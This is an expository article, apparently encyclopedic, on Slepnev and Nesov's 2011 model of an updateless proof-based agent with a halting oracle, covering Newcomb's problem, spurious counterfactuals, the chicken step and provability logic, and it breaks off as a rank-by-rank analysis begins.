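# Updateless proof-based agents with a halting oracle

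## Proof-searching agents, universe programs and halting oracles

An updateless proof-based agent with a halting oracle is a mathematical model of a decision-maker as a computer program that picks an action based on what a formal system of arithmetic can prove about the results of each available action. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who both wrote on the discussion site LessWrong, worked out the model in late 2011, and Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai had proposed two years earlier. Nobody could build a halting oracle, so the model is a definition of good choice rather than a practical algorithm.

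Decision theory usually treats the outcome as a function of the action, so an agent can evaluate each action and choose the one with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its own environment has no such function to consult. If the environment is deterministic and the agent is part of it, only one action will ever occur. To call that action optimal, one must first define what it means to say that a different action would have been worse.

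### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A very reliable predictor prepares two boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The big box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only the big box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. The player then either takes only the big box ("one-boxing") or takes both ("two-boxing").

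By the time the player chooses, the contents can no longer change, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the big box holds. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they physically cause, therefore recommends two-boxing. Yet one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a variant with transparent boxes and holds that the two-boxers are the rational ones, even though most of them leave with much less than one-boxers.

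Soares and Fallenstein take the opposite side in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using an example in which two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and therefore defects whatever p is. But identical deterministic programs return identical outputs, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

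Slepnev and Nesov's model scores a program by the payoff it receives, without settling what "rational" ought to mean. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores $999,000 more than two-boxing.

### What "updateless" means

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described a decision algorithm that never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it observes. The algorithm uses an observation to identify which of its possible inputs it has received, but still weighs the effects of its output across all the worlds it cared about at the start. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a later, tidier definition, in which the best agent is the one whose policy (a complete mapping from observations to actions) is best according to its prior beliefs.

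The difference shows in "counterfactual mugging", a puzzle Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After seeing heads, an updateless agent pays, while an agent following causal decision theory refuses, even though it would have promised to pay if asked early enough.

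This feature is nearly invisible in the 2011 model because the agent program takes no input, so a policy is just a single action. In the discussion of an earlier post, Nesov suggested a way to bring observations back in, which is to let the "action" the agent selects be a small program from observations to moves. Without that change, the model is updateless only in that it treats the output of a decision algorithm as one fact with effects everywhere the output matters, including inside a predictor.

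### A universe program that contains the agent

Dai had proposed viewing the physical universe as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine. Slepnev and Nesov took this literally. The universe program U returns a number, the utility. The agent program A returns an action. Somewhere in its code U calls A, or contains something equivalent to A. Newcomb's problem becomes a few lines, with action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing:

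```
def U():
    small = 1000
    big = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return big
    return small + big
```

The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the choice. A has access to the full source code of both programs. A program can contain a copy of its own source through a standard technique called quining. There is no randomness and no missing information, so A's only limitation is that it has not yet deduced everything that follows from the source code.

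For the program above, A could replace each call to A() with the constant 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and compare. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains why this does not work in general. Suppose the predictor runs another program, agent2, whose code looks nothing like A's but which always gives the same output. Replacing only the visible call to A varies the action while holding the prediction fixed, and that comparison favours two-boxing. U has no parameters and its output follows from its code alone, so no line of U is the "control variable", and the agent has to work out how the output of U depends on the output of A.

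Proof can make that discovery. The agent looks for theorems of the form

A() = a ⇒ U() = u

where a is an action and u a number, and it takes the action with the highest u that it finds. Slepnev had put forward a version of this rule in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), with a cap on the length of the proofs. In Newcomb's problem the theorems are easy. Assume A() = 1: then the big box holds 1,000,000 and U returns it. Assume A() = 2: then the big box holds 0 and U returns 1,000 + 0. Neither derivation looks at the code of A. If agent2 makes the prediction, the proofs need one more step, a proof that agent2 and A agree, and any proof of that fact will serve however different the two programs look.

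### Formal systems, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in S is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The axioms and rules are precise enough that a computer can check any proof. S is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs, so "A() = 1" abbreviates a long statement of arithmetic.

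S is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement. S is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent, because PA cannot refute the axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false.

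The box, □, stands for provability: □p is the statement that p has a proof in PA. It is itself a statement of arithmetic, about the existence of a number that encodes a proof, so PA can prove things about what PA proves. How far this self-knowledge reaches is the subject of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb found in the 1950s in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Everything that PA proves is true, and one might expect PA to be able to establish this case by case, proving "if p is provable, then p" for every p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves that conditional only in the trivial case where it already proves p. In symbols:

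if PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p

where "PA ⊢" means "PA proves". PA also proves the theorem about itself, in the form □(□p → p) → □p.

Taking p to be a contradiction such as 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent that acts on proofs is built so that finding a proof of p causes it to behave in a way that makes p true. If PA can verify this, then PA proves □p → p, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, PA proves p, even if p describes the agent making a very bad decision.

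### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

The proof-searching rule can fail on a problem that humans would find easy. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U returns the amount taken. Ideally, the agent would find the theorems "A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5" and "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 10".

In formal logic, however, "p ⇒ q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it holds whenever p is false. Suppose A is an ordinary program that returns 5. Then "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0" and "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000" are both true. S can also prove both, because a complete step-by-step record of A's run is in effect a proof that A() = 5. From this S can prove A() ≠ 10, and then any implication that begins with "A() = 10".

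Suppose the agent's search finds proofs of "A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5" and "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0". The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. This makes "A() = 10" false, and therefore makes "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0" true. The reasoning contains no mistake, and S can be sound. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of the implication about taking $10 a spurious proof. *Spurious counterfactuals* are provable statements of the form "if I do a, the result is u" that hold only because the agent provably does not do a. This example shows only that the bad outcome is possible, but for some agents Löb's theorem makes it certain.

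Soares and Fallenstein give an example that does not rely on circularity. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and proof search is used to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it will select Med as the best action.

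The difficulty arises because a utility maximizer compares actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) contrasts the maximizer with an agent that acts as soon as it has proved that some action reaches a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. That agent relies on a single implication, about the action it then takes. Since the antecedent is true, the conclusion must be true as well. A maximizer also relies on implications about the actions it rejects, whose antecedents are all false.

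The problem remains when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent usually assesses an action by conditioning on it, but if the action has probability zero, calculating the conditional probability of an outcome requires dividing by zero.

### Limits on proof length, and the oracle

An ordinary program that eventually returns an action cannot prevent spurious proofs from existing. According to Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, the best one can hope for is that the agent does not find such a proof before it has decided. The agents of 2010 relied on this, with a limit on proof length to make the search stop.

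The limit on the proof search was disliked for more than one reason. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it a magic constant, because it is written into the agent's code and the universe program alone doesn't determine how large it should be. If the limit is too small, the search ends before it reaches the useful proofs. Removing it is no better, because an agent that stops at the first statement it finds for each action may find a silly one before the serious one.

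The agent's action then depends on the order in which it searches proofs. In Nesov's example for Newcomb's problem, a contrived but correct inference system lists "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" at the very beginning. An agent with this system two-boxes, which makes both statements true. Searching short proofs first helps in simple problems, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that it offers no general protection. Adding a long computation to the branch of U that pays $10 lengthens the non-spurious proof, which has to include that computation, while the spurious proof can omit the branch and stay about as short as before.

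Readers of the 2011 post suggested defining silly implications as those whose shortest proof works by refuting the antecedent. Slepnev replied that someone could rig the formal system to make chosen proofs longer than others, and the criterion would then give wrong answers. Nobody had a general way to distinguish serious counterfactuals from silly ones. In a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), one of the model's two authors recalled that the oracle was introduced mostly to remove the arbitrary time limit (cousin_it was Slepnev's user name).

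A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops or runs forever. No program can do this. If some program H could, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D. This argument does not apply to the oracle, because the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, meaning those that do not consult it.

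A halting oracle can be used as a provability oracle. For any statement p, one can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in S and halts if it finds a proof of p. This program halts exactly when S proves p, so a single query to the halting oracle determines whether p is provable. Without the oracle, the search would find a proof if one exists but would otherwise run forever. Benson-Tilsen (2014) assumes the oracle for this reason when restating the model.

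The statement p may well be about A, which consults the oracle. This is not a problem because the program that searches for the proof makes no oracle calls. S does need a few axioms about how the oracle behaves. In the discussion of the 2011 post, Slepnev thought that Newcomb's problem would require very few, perhaps only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. From this, S can prove that the two calls to A in the universe program agree.

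With the oracle, the agent needs no limit on its proof search. But the oracle alone would not prevent spurious counterfactuals. If S proved A() ≠ 10, the oracle would confirm that S proves both "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0" and "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000", and the agent would have no basis for preferring either. Slepnev and Nesov therefore added a rule called the chicken step, under which the agent takes action a if S proves that the agent will not take it.

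## The oracle agent and how it solves Newcomb's problem

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* puts the agent into a universe program for Newcomb's problem, where U calls A once to fill the big box and once to make the choice. Both programs may consult the oracle, but A asks it only whether S proves particular statements. The agent has three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a. This is the chicken step.
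2. For every action a, find a number u such that S proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u. If some action has no such u, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Return the action with the highest u found in step 2.

The search in step 2 always ends, even though there are infinitely many numbers u to consider. A first asks the oracle whether S proves any statement of the form A() = a ⇒ U() = u. If S does, A searches the proofs until it finds one and reads off u. If S doesn't, A fails without returning an action.

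In his post, Slepnev credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself, and Nesov gave the details in a comment, which Slepnev confirmed. Nesov had worked out the chicken step in April 2011, when members of their decision theory mailing list were still studying agents without oracles. He phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the chicken step gives a much nicer result there. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, also credits Nesov with the step.

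### The proof that the agent one-boxes

Slepnev's proof consists of two lemmas. Action 1 is again one-boxing and action 2 two-boxing.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000.

*Proof.* Both calls to A return the same value, so in S we can assume A() = 1, follow the code of U to get 1,000,000, and then follow the code in the same way for A() = 2.

One reader wondered whether a serious counterfactual might be one that S can prove without looking at A's code, as it can with these two. Slepnev replied that A does not receive U divided into A and everything else, and has to find the copies of itself in U.

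**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, S proves no other utility for either action.

*Proof.* Suppose S proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 42. By Lemma 1, S also proves A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000. U returns only one number, so S derives a contradiction from A() = 1 and therefore proves A() ≠ 1. The oracle reports this to A during the chicken step, and A returns 1. S has proved a false statement, so it is not sound. The same argument works for action 2 and for any number in place of 42.

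If S proves both A() ≠ 1 and A() ≠ 2, A returns whichever action it checks first. This does not affect the argument, because S has still proved that A does not take that action.

If S is sound, the chicken step never returns anything, because returning would mean that S had proved something false. Step 2 finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and by Lemma 2 it can find no other values. Step 3 therefore returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

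The order of the proof search no longer matters. A contrived inference system could mislead the earlier agents by listing "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0" first, but a sound system cannot prove that statement about the oracle agent.

### Unsound, but not necessarily inconsistent

Slepnev first wrote that the chicken step would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader, Misha, corrected him. If S proves A() ≠ 1 and A then returns 1, S has proved a false statement and is therefore unsound. S is inconsistent only if it also proves A() = 1, and it may not be able to prove this even though it is true.

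Misha showed where such a proof would fail. Suppose A checks action 2 before action 1, and S proves A() ≠ 1. To prove A() = 1, S would have to retrace the chicken step. S can prove that it proves A() ≠ 1 by checking the proof. But A reaches action 1 only if S does not prove A() ≠ 2, so S would also have to prove that it does not prove A() ≠ 2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so S would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids if S is consistent. S can therefore prove a false statement about A and still be consistent.

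For the action that A checks first, Slepnev's original word turns out to be right. Call this action a, and suppose S proves A() ≠ a. Then:

- S proves "if S proves A() ≠ a, then A() = a", by reading the code of A.
- S proves "S proves A() ≠ a", by checking the proof.
- S therefore proves A() = a, and is inconsistent.

The discussion under the post reached a weaker result for the action checked second. If S proves that A does not take that action, then adding the axiom "S is consistent" makes S inconsistent. So with two actions, the one-boxing proof can replace soundness with a somewhat weaker assumption, that S remains consistent when this axiom is added. Assuming soundness is simpler and covers any number of actions.

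The first line of this argument uses S, a theory of whole numbers, to reason about what an oracle-calling program does. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains why this is possible. For any programming language with access to a halting oracle, there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers exactly when the first encodes a program that halts and returns the second. "A() = a" abbreviates an instance of that formula, so PA can be used to reason about A even though no ordinary computer could run it.

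### Why the proof needs a stronger system

S can prove Lemma 1, but if S is consistent it cannot prove the conclusion of Lemma 2. That conclusion is that S does *not* prove certain statements, which, as above, implies that S is consistent. The proof that A one-boxes therefore needs a system that can prove, or simply assumes, that S is sound. Slepnev suggested that if S is PA, something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, will probably do. The agent would work just as well with ZFC as its S, but then the proof would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

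One commenter thought this made the whole result suspect. A system that proves A() = 1 also proves A() ≠ 2. If A used that system, the chicken step would make A return 2, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The commenter concluded that any system able to carry out the proof must be unsound. The argument is valid for S, and it shows that a sound S cannot prove which action A takes. It does not apply to ZFC when S is PA. A queries the oracle only about what PA proves, so ZFC can prove A() = 1 without affecting what A does.

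### Optimality relative to a formal system

Nothing in Lemma 2 is special to Newcomb's problem. In general, suppose that S is sound and that for every action a there is a number u(a) such that S proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u(a). Then:

- S proves no other utility for any action, so u(a) is unique.
- A returns an action for which u(a) is highest.
- U returns exactly that number, because the implication for the chosen action is true and so is its antecedent.

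The 2011 description does not specify which action the agent takes if two tie for the highest utility. Benson-Tilsen's version takes the one with the higher number.

The function u maps actions to outcomes, which an agent inside its own environment seemed to have no way to do. It depends on what S can prove, because truth alone does not determine a unique outcome for each action. Once A has one-boxed, A() = 2 is false, so "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 0" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" are both true, but S proves only the second. The claim that two-boxing would have been worse therefore has a definite meaning relative to S. With a weaker system, some action might have no provable utility, and the agent would fail.

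The agent also fails in some cases where the choice looks easy. It needs a utility for every action, so it fails if S cannot evaluate even one, however good the others are. One reader proposed assigning such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call the result optimal. Actions without a provable utility often arise in games between players in different positions, and he did not want to imply he had a good solution for those.

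A program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, but only because the programmer worked out the answer beforehand. The agent derives the answer from U, so the same three steps work for many different universe programs. If someone edits U so that the player who returns 2 takes only the big box, and the predictor fills that box when it expects action 2, the constant program does badly. The three steps return 2 without any change, because Lemma 1 now holds with the actions swapped. If someone rewrites U as a program that looks quite different but that S can prove equivalent, S proves the same utilities with one extra step, and the agent still one-boxes. The argument also applies to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

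### Utilities that the agent cannot compare

Step 3 assumes that A can determine which of two utilities is higher. In *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the LessWrong user Karl objected that this holds for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general. Fractions have a canonical form, such as 3/4, and can be compared with simple arithmetic. Real numbers have no canonical form, so S has to refer to them by descriptions, and no general method can determine whether two descriptions refer to the same number.

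A halting oracle can compare two real numbers that ordinary programs compute to any desired precision, because it can determine whether a search for a gap between them ever stops. But this may not work if U itself consults the oracle. The search may then have to consult it too, and a halting oracle cannot determine for every such program whether it stops.

Karl added that the order of two described numbers can depend on what A returns. An extreme case is the description "the output of U". S trivially proves both A() = 1 ⇒ U() = U() and A() = 2 ⇒ U() = U(). If step 2 accepted descriptions, it could find this one for both actions, and step 3 would have nothing to compare. Lemma 2 would also fail, because two different descriptions of a utility need not contradict each other.

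The objection limits how U may express utilities, but it doesn't affect the one-boxing proof, since all the amounts in Newcomb's problem are whole numbers. Karl proposed an algorithm that needs no oracle and searches for rational lower bounds on the utility. A reply to his post suggested instead keeping the chicken step and narrowing a rational interval for each action until the intervals no longer overlap. This finds the best action if all the utilities differ, but if the best two are equal, their intervals always overlap and the narrowing never ends.

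*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents a version of the agent that never compares numbers. It receives a finite list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it asks the oracle whether each option provably leads to that outcome, and returns the first one that does. If none does, it moves on to the next outcome. This search order serves much the same purpose as the chicken step. If PA proved that the agent would not choose some option, it would also prove that the option leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would choose it unless it found another such option first.

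### Choosing policies instead of actions

In Soares and Fallenstein's version, as in Dai's theory, the agent chooses among policies. In an earlier form of the theory, the agent chose only an action for the observation it received. According to LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory, Dai found cases where such an agent fails to coordinate its responses. If the reward depends on the combination of its responses to two different observations, the agent cannot evaluate either response separately.

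Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer selecting policies. An agent that does so can always choose the policy that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always imitate a policy-selecting one.

The oracle agent A now returns a policy π instead of an action, and its three steps run over policies. Wherever the agent would observe something and respond, U looks up the response in π. If there are finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many policies.

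Counterfactual mugging shows what the change achieves. The predictor asks for $100 on heads and, on tails, pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on heads. (The original puzzle has heads and tails the other way round.) The agent makes a decision only on heads, so there are two policies, Pay and Refuse. U has no randomness, so it computes both branches and returns their average:

```
def U():
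    policy = A()
    pays = (policy("heads") == "pay")
    heads = -100 if pays else 0
    tails = 10000 if pays else 0
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

S proves A() = Pay ⇒ U() = 4,950 and A() = Refuse ⇒ U() = 0. The proof of Lemma 2 still applies with policies in place of actions, so the agent can find only these utilities in step 2. It returns Pay and hands over the $100 when the coin lands heads.

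Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, made the payment as unattractive as possible. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract to commit itself, and the predictor will never return. The oracle agent would refuse if its universe program, U, contained only the heads branch. It pays because U also includes the branch that did not happen, with a weight of one half. The three steps do not determine that weight, so whoever writes U has to supply it, and it serves as the agent's prior beliefs.

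A commenter on Nesov's post challenged this point with a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay the first one. Suppose the agent meets the second predictor with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p. Paying is then worth 4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better as long as p is below about 0.33. Whether an updateless agent pays such predictors therefore depends on the probabilities in U.

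Policies also matter in problems without chance. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the agent's source code and a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can deactivate the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The researcher can predict this, so an agent that follows causal decision theory gets blackmailed.

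The proof-based agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent starts with 0 and considers Pay. If it pays, the researcher has released the virus and the agent has lost money, so PA has no proof that Pay leads to 0. The agent then considers Refuse. If A() = Refuse, the copy of A that the researcher examines also refuses, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. PA can prove this, so the agent returns Refuse without considering −100 or −150.

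## What the oracle decides and what the agent still cannot prove

The agent bases its choices on the oracle's answers about whether statements are provable in S. If S is sound, a "yes" also means that the statement is true. A "no" means only that S has no proof of the statement, which may still be true. When a statement is undecidable in S, S proves neither it nor its negation, so the oracle answers "no" to both, and these answers don't determine which one is true.

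A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* tried to turn this gap into a contradiction, with a program that has two different actions, a and b:

```
def A():
    if Provable("A() == a"):
        return b
    return a
```

If S proves A() = a, the program returns b and S has proved a falsehood. If S doesn't prove it, the program returns a, and S is missing a proof of something true. If S is sound, the second case holds without contradiction, and the oracle's "no" was correct. The reader concluded that a system missing such a proof did not deserve to be called an oracle. Slepnev replied that every oracle studied in theoretical computer science leaves some questions about its own users unanswered. This one can answer enough other questions about them for the agent to decide.

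The reader had in effect written Gödel's sentence as a program. "A() = a" is true exactly when S does not prove it, and Gödel used a sentence with this property to show that arithmetic is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any such sentence for PA is provably equivalent to "PA is consistent". With PA as S, the program therefore returns a if PA is consistent and b if it isn't.

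PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a program can check whether PA is consistent by asking the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1. The program can then act on facts PA cannot prove, and the action of Slepnev and Nesov's agent depends on such facts.

### Questions about programs that use the oracle

Another reader doubted that the oracle could answer any question about a program that calls it. A halting oracle answers according to a fixed list of the programs that halt, so the list must be defined before the oracle can be, and "the programs that halt when they have an oracle for this very list" does not define one.

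Slepnev answered that A uses the oracle only to check whether a search for proofs in S halts, never whether such a program does. The search makes no oracle calls. The statement to be proved may mention A, but the search never runs A.

To prove the two useful implications in Newcomb's problem, S needs only the assumption that the oracle gives equal answers to equal questions. Slepnev thought S could also include the full definition of a halting oracle without causing problems. S needs that definition to reason about the chicken step, because the reasoning relies on the oracle answering "yes" exactly when S has a proof. PA can express this condition, so S is PA from here on.

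### Why PA cannot prove what the agent does

If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing the run. The trace of a program with an oracle also contains the oracle's answers, and PA would have to prove that each one is correct.

PA can confirm any correct "yes". If PA proves p, some number encodes the proof, and PA can check that number line by line. This is one of three conditions on the provability formula that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses to derive Gödel's second theorem:

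- If PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p.
- PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- PA ⊢ □p → □□p.

The last condition means that PA can itself prove that it is able to confirm a "yes".

When the oracle answers "no", meaning that a statement p has no proof in PA, PA cannot prove that answer. Suppose PA proved ¬□p. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including p, so PA could use ¬□p to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

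This holds even when p is plainly false. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1, the paper's name for PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", does prove that no such proof exists. PA+1 proves that PA proves defection, so if PA also proved cooperation, it would be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out.

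The oracle agent begins with the chicken step, where every answer is "no" if PA is sound. A trace of A's run therefore cannot get past the first question.

The chicken step also prevents PA from proving A's action without tracing the run, because a proof of A() = 1 would give a proof of A() ≠ 2 and make PA unsound.

An agent's action can be provable even if the agent consults an oracle. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, an agent without the chicken step can take action a1 for a utility of 10 or a2 for 5. It first asks whether PA proves "A() = a1 ⇒ U() = 10", and returns a1 if the answer is "yes". The implication follows from the code of U, so the answer is "yes". PA can prove that this is the answer, and therefore proves A() = a1. Slepnev and Nesov's agent differs because it can reach its decision only after a series of "no" answers.

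Slepnev summed up the effect by writing that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". The universe program is still deterministic, but there is no action that PA can prove the agent won't take. So for any action a, adding "A() = a" to PA as an axiom never leads to a contradiction. One commenter noted that the chicken step guarantees a consistent theory of the consequences of each action.

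PA can still prove what U returns *if* A takes a given action. In the discussion of his 2012 post, Nesov described such events as unpredictable unconditionally but predictable conditionally. He suggested this combination might be a good candidate for what it means to gain control over an event.

PA can prove that two programs return the same thing even when it cannot prove what either returns. In the 2011 discussion, Slepnev considered a game between A and a different agent, B, and argued that PA cannot prove A() = B() because it cannot prove that A's chicken step won't return an action. He withdrew the argument after a reader objected that the same reasoning would apply to any agent of this type, although PA can certainly prove A() = A().

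### When the chicken step would return an action

PA cannot prove that the chicken step never returns an action, but it can prove much about what would have to go wrong for that to happen. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and A tests a first.

If PA proves A() ≠ a, then A returns a, PA can confirm this, and PA is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument itself. With ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the result is

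PA ⊢ □(A() ≠ a) → □⊥

Now suppose that PA proves A() ≠ b. The chicken step returns b unless it has already returned a, which gives the following argument:

1. From the code of A, PA proves "if PA proves A() ≠ b, then either A() = b or PA proves A() ≠ a".
2. PA confirms that it proves A() ≠ b, so it proves "either A() = b or PA proves A() ≠ a".
3. By assumption PA also proves A() ≠ b, which leaves "PA proves A() ≠ a".
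4. By the result for action a, PA proves "PA is inconsistent".

PA+1 has the opposite statement as an axiom, so PA+1 is inconsistent. PA itself may still be consistent.

Both results also hold in the other direction. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A() ≠ a, so A returns a. Suppose instead that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. Then PA proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that A returns a, and hence that A() ≠ b. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ a. The chicken step therefore skips a and returns b.

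Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, rebuilt the agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. Some of the proofs there, including one that two such agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, divide into the same three cases:

- PA is inconsistent.
- PA is consistent, but PA+1 is inconsistent.
- PA+1 is consistent.

In the first two cases, the chicken step fixes the action regardless of the decision problem. The agent compares utilities only if PA+1 is consistent. If PA is sound, then PA+1 is consistent, but PA cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent. A proof in PA about the agent therefore has to cover all three cases.

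### Worlds of rank n

Provability logic, or GL, turns this case analysis into a method of calculation. Its formulas are built from letters for arbitrary statements, the symbol ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic, the second of the three conditions above, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form.

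Logicians usually evaluate modal formulas in a model made up of "worlds", where each world has access to certain others. The formula □p is true at a world w if p is true at every world that w has access to. A model of GL can branch in complicated ways, but it must not contain an endless chain of worlds, each with access to the next.

The branching makes no difference to closed formulas, which contain no letters, such as □⊥ or ¬□□⊥. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) cites the standard result that the truth of a closed formula at a world depends only on the world's rank, the length of the longest path from it to a dead end, so a single line of worlds with ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough to evaluate these formulas. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a matching theorem that adding an axiom forcing the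 worlds into a line does not let GL prove any new closed formulas.

In this linear model, the box has a simple rule:

□p is true at rank n if p is true at every rank below n.

There are no ranks below 0, so □p is true at rank 0 for every p. In particular, □⊥ is true there, so rank 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. The formula ⊥ is false at every rank, so at rank 0 a falsehood is "provable". This is strange but not contradictory, because PA cannot refute the statement that PA is inconsistent.

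At rank 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at rank 0, but □□⊥ is true because □⊥ is true at rank 0. In general, ⊥ with n boxes in front is true at exactly the ranks below n. These formulas correspond to a tower of systems that Barasz and colleagues use, in which PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the extra axiom that PA+n is consistent. That axiom is equivalent to the negation of ⊥ with n+1 boxes. The three cases become rank 0, rank 1, and ranks 2 and above.

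Three rules connect the model to arithmetic:

- PA proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every rank.
- PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at rank n and every higher rank.
- A closed formula is actually true exactly when it is true at all sufficiently high ranks.

The last rule follows from a normal form theorem that *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) presents. Every closed formula is equivalent to a combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of formulas that consist of boxes followed by ⊥. These component formulas are all false at high enough ranks. If PA is sound, they are also false in reality, so the combination has the same truth value in reality as at those ranks.

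At rank n, the system PA+n is inconsistent. If PA is sound, however, every system in the tower is consistent, so no single rank represents reality. The low ranks represent possibilities that PA cannot exclude.

A good first example is the program that returns b if PA proves A() = a, and a otherwise. At rank 0 everything is provable, including A() = a, so the program returns b. This makes A() = a false at rank 0 and therefore unprovable at every higher rank, so the program returns a at all of them. As expected, the program actually returns a, which PA+1 can prove but PA cannot.

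### The Newcomb agent, rank by rank

The agent's definition is circular, since A acts on what is provable about A. The model still determines A's action at each rank because A refers to itself only in questions to the oracle. These questions become boxed formulas, whose truth at rank n depends only on lower ranks. The universe program may also run A directly, so U's value at a rank can depend on A's action at that same rank. We therefore compute the oracle's answers, then the action, then the utility at each rank, starting from rank 0.

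For Newcomb's problem, let A test action 1 (one-boxing) before action 2 (two-boxing).

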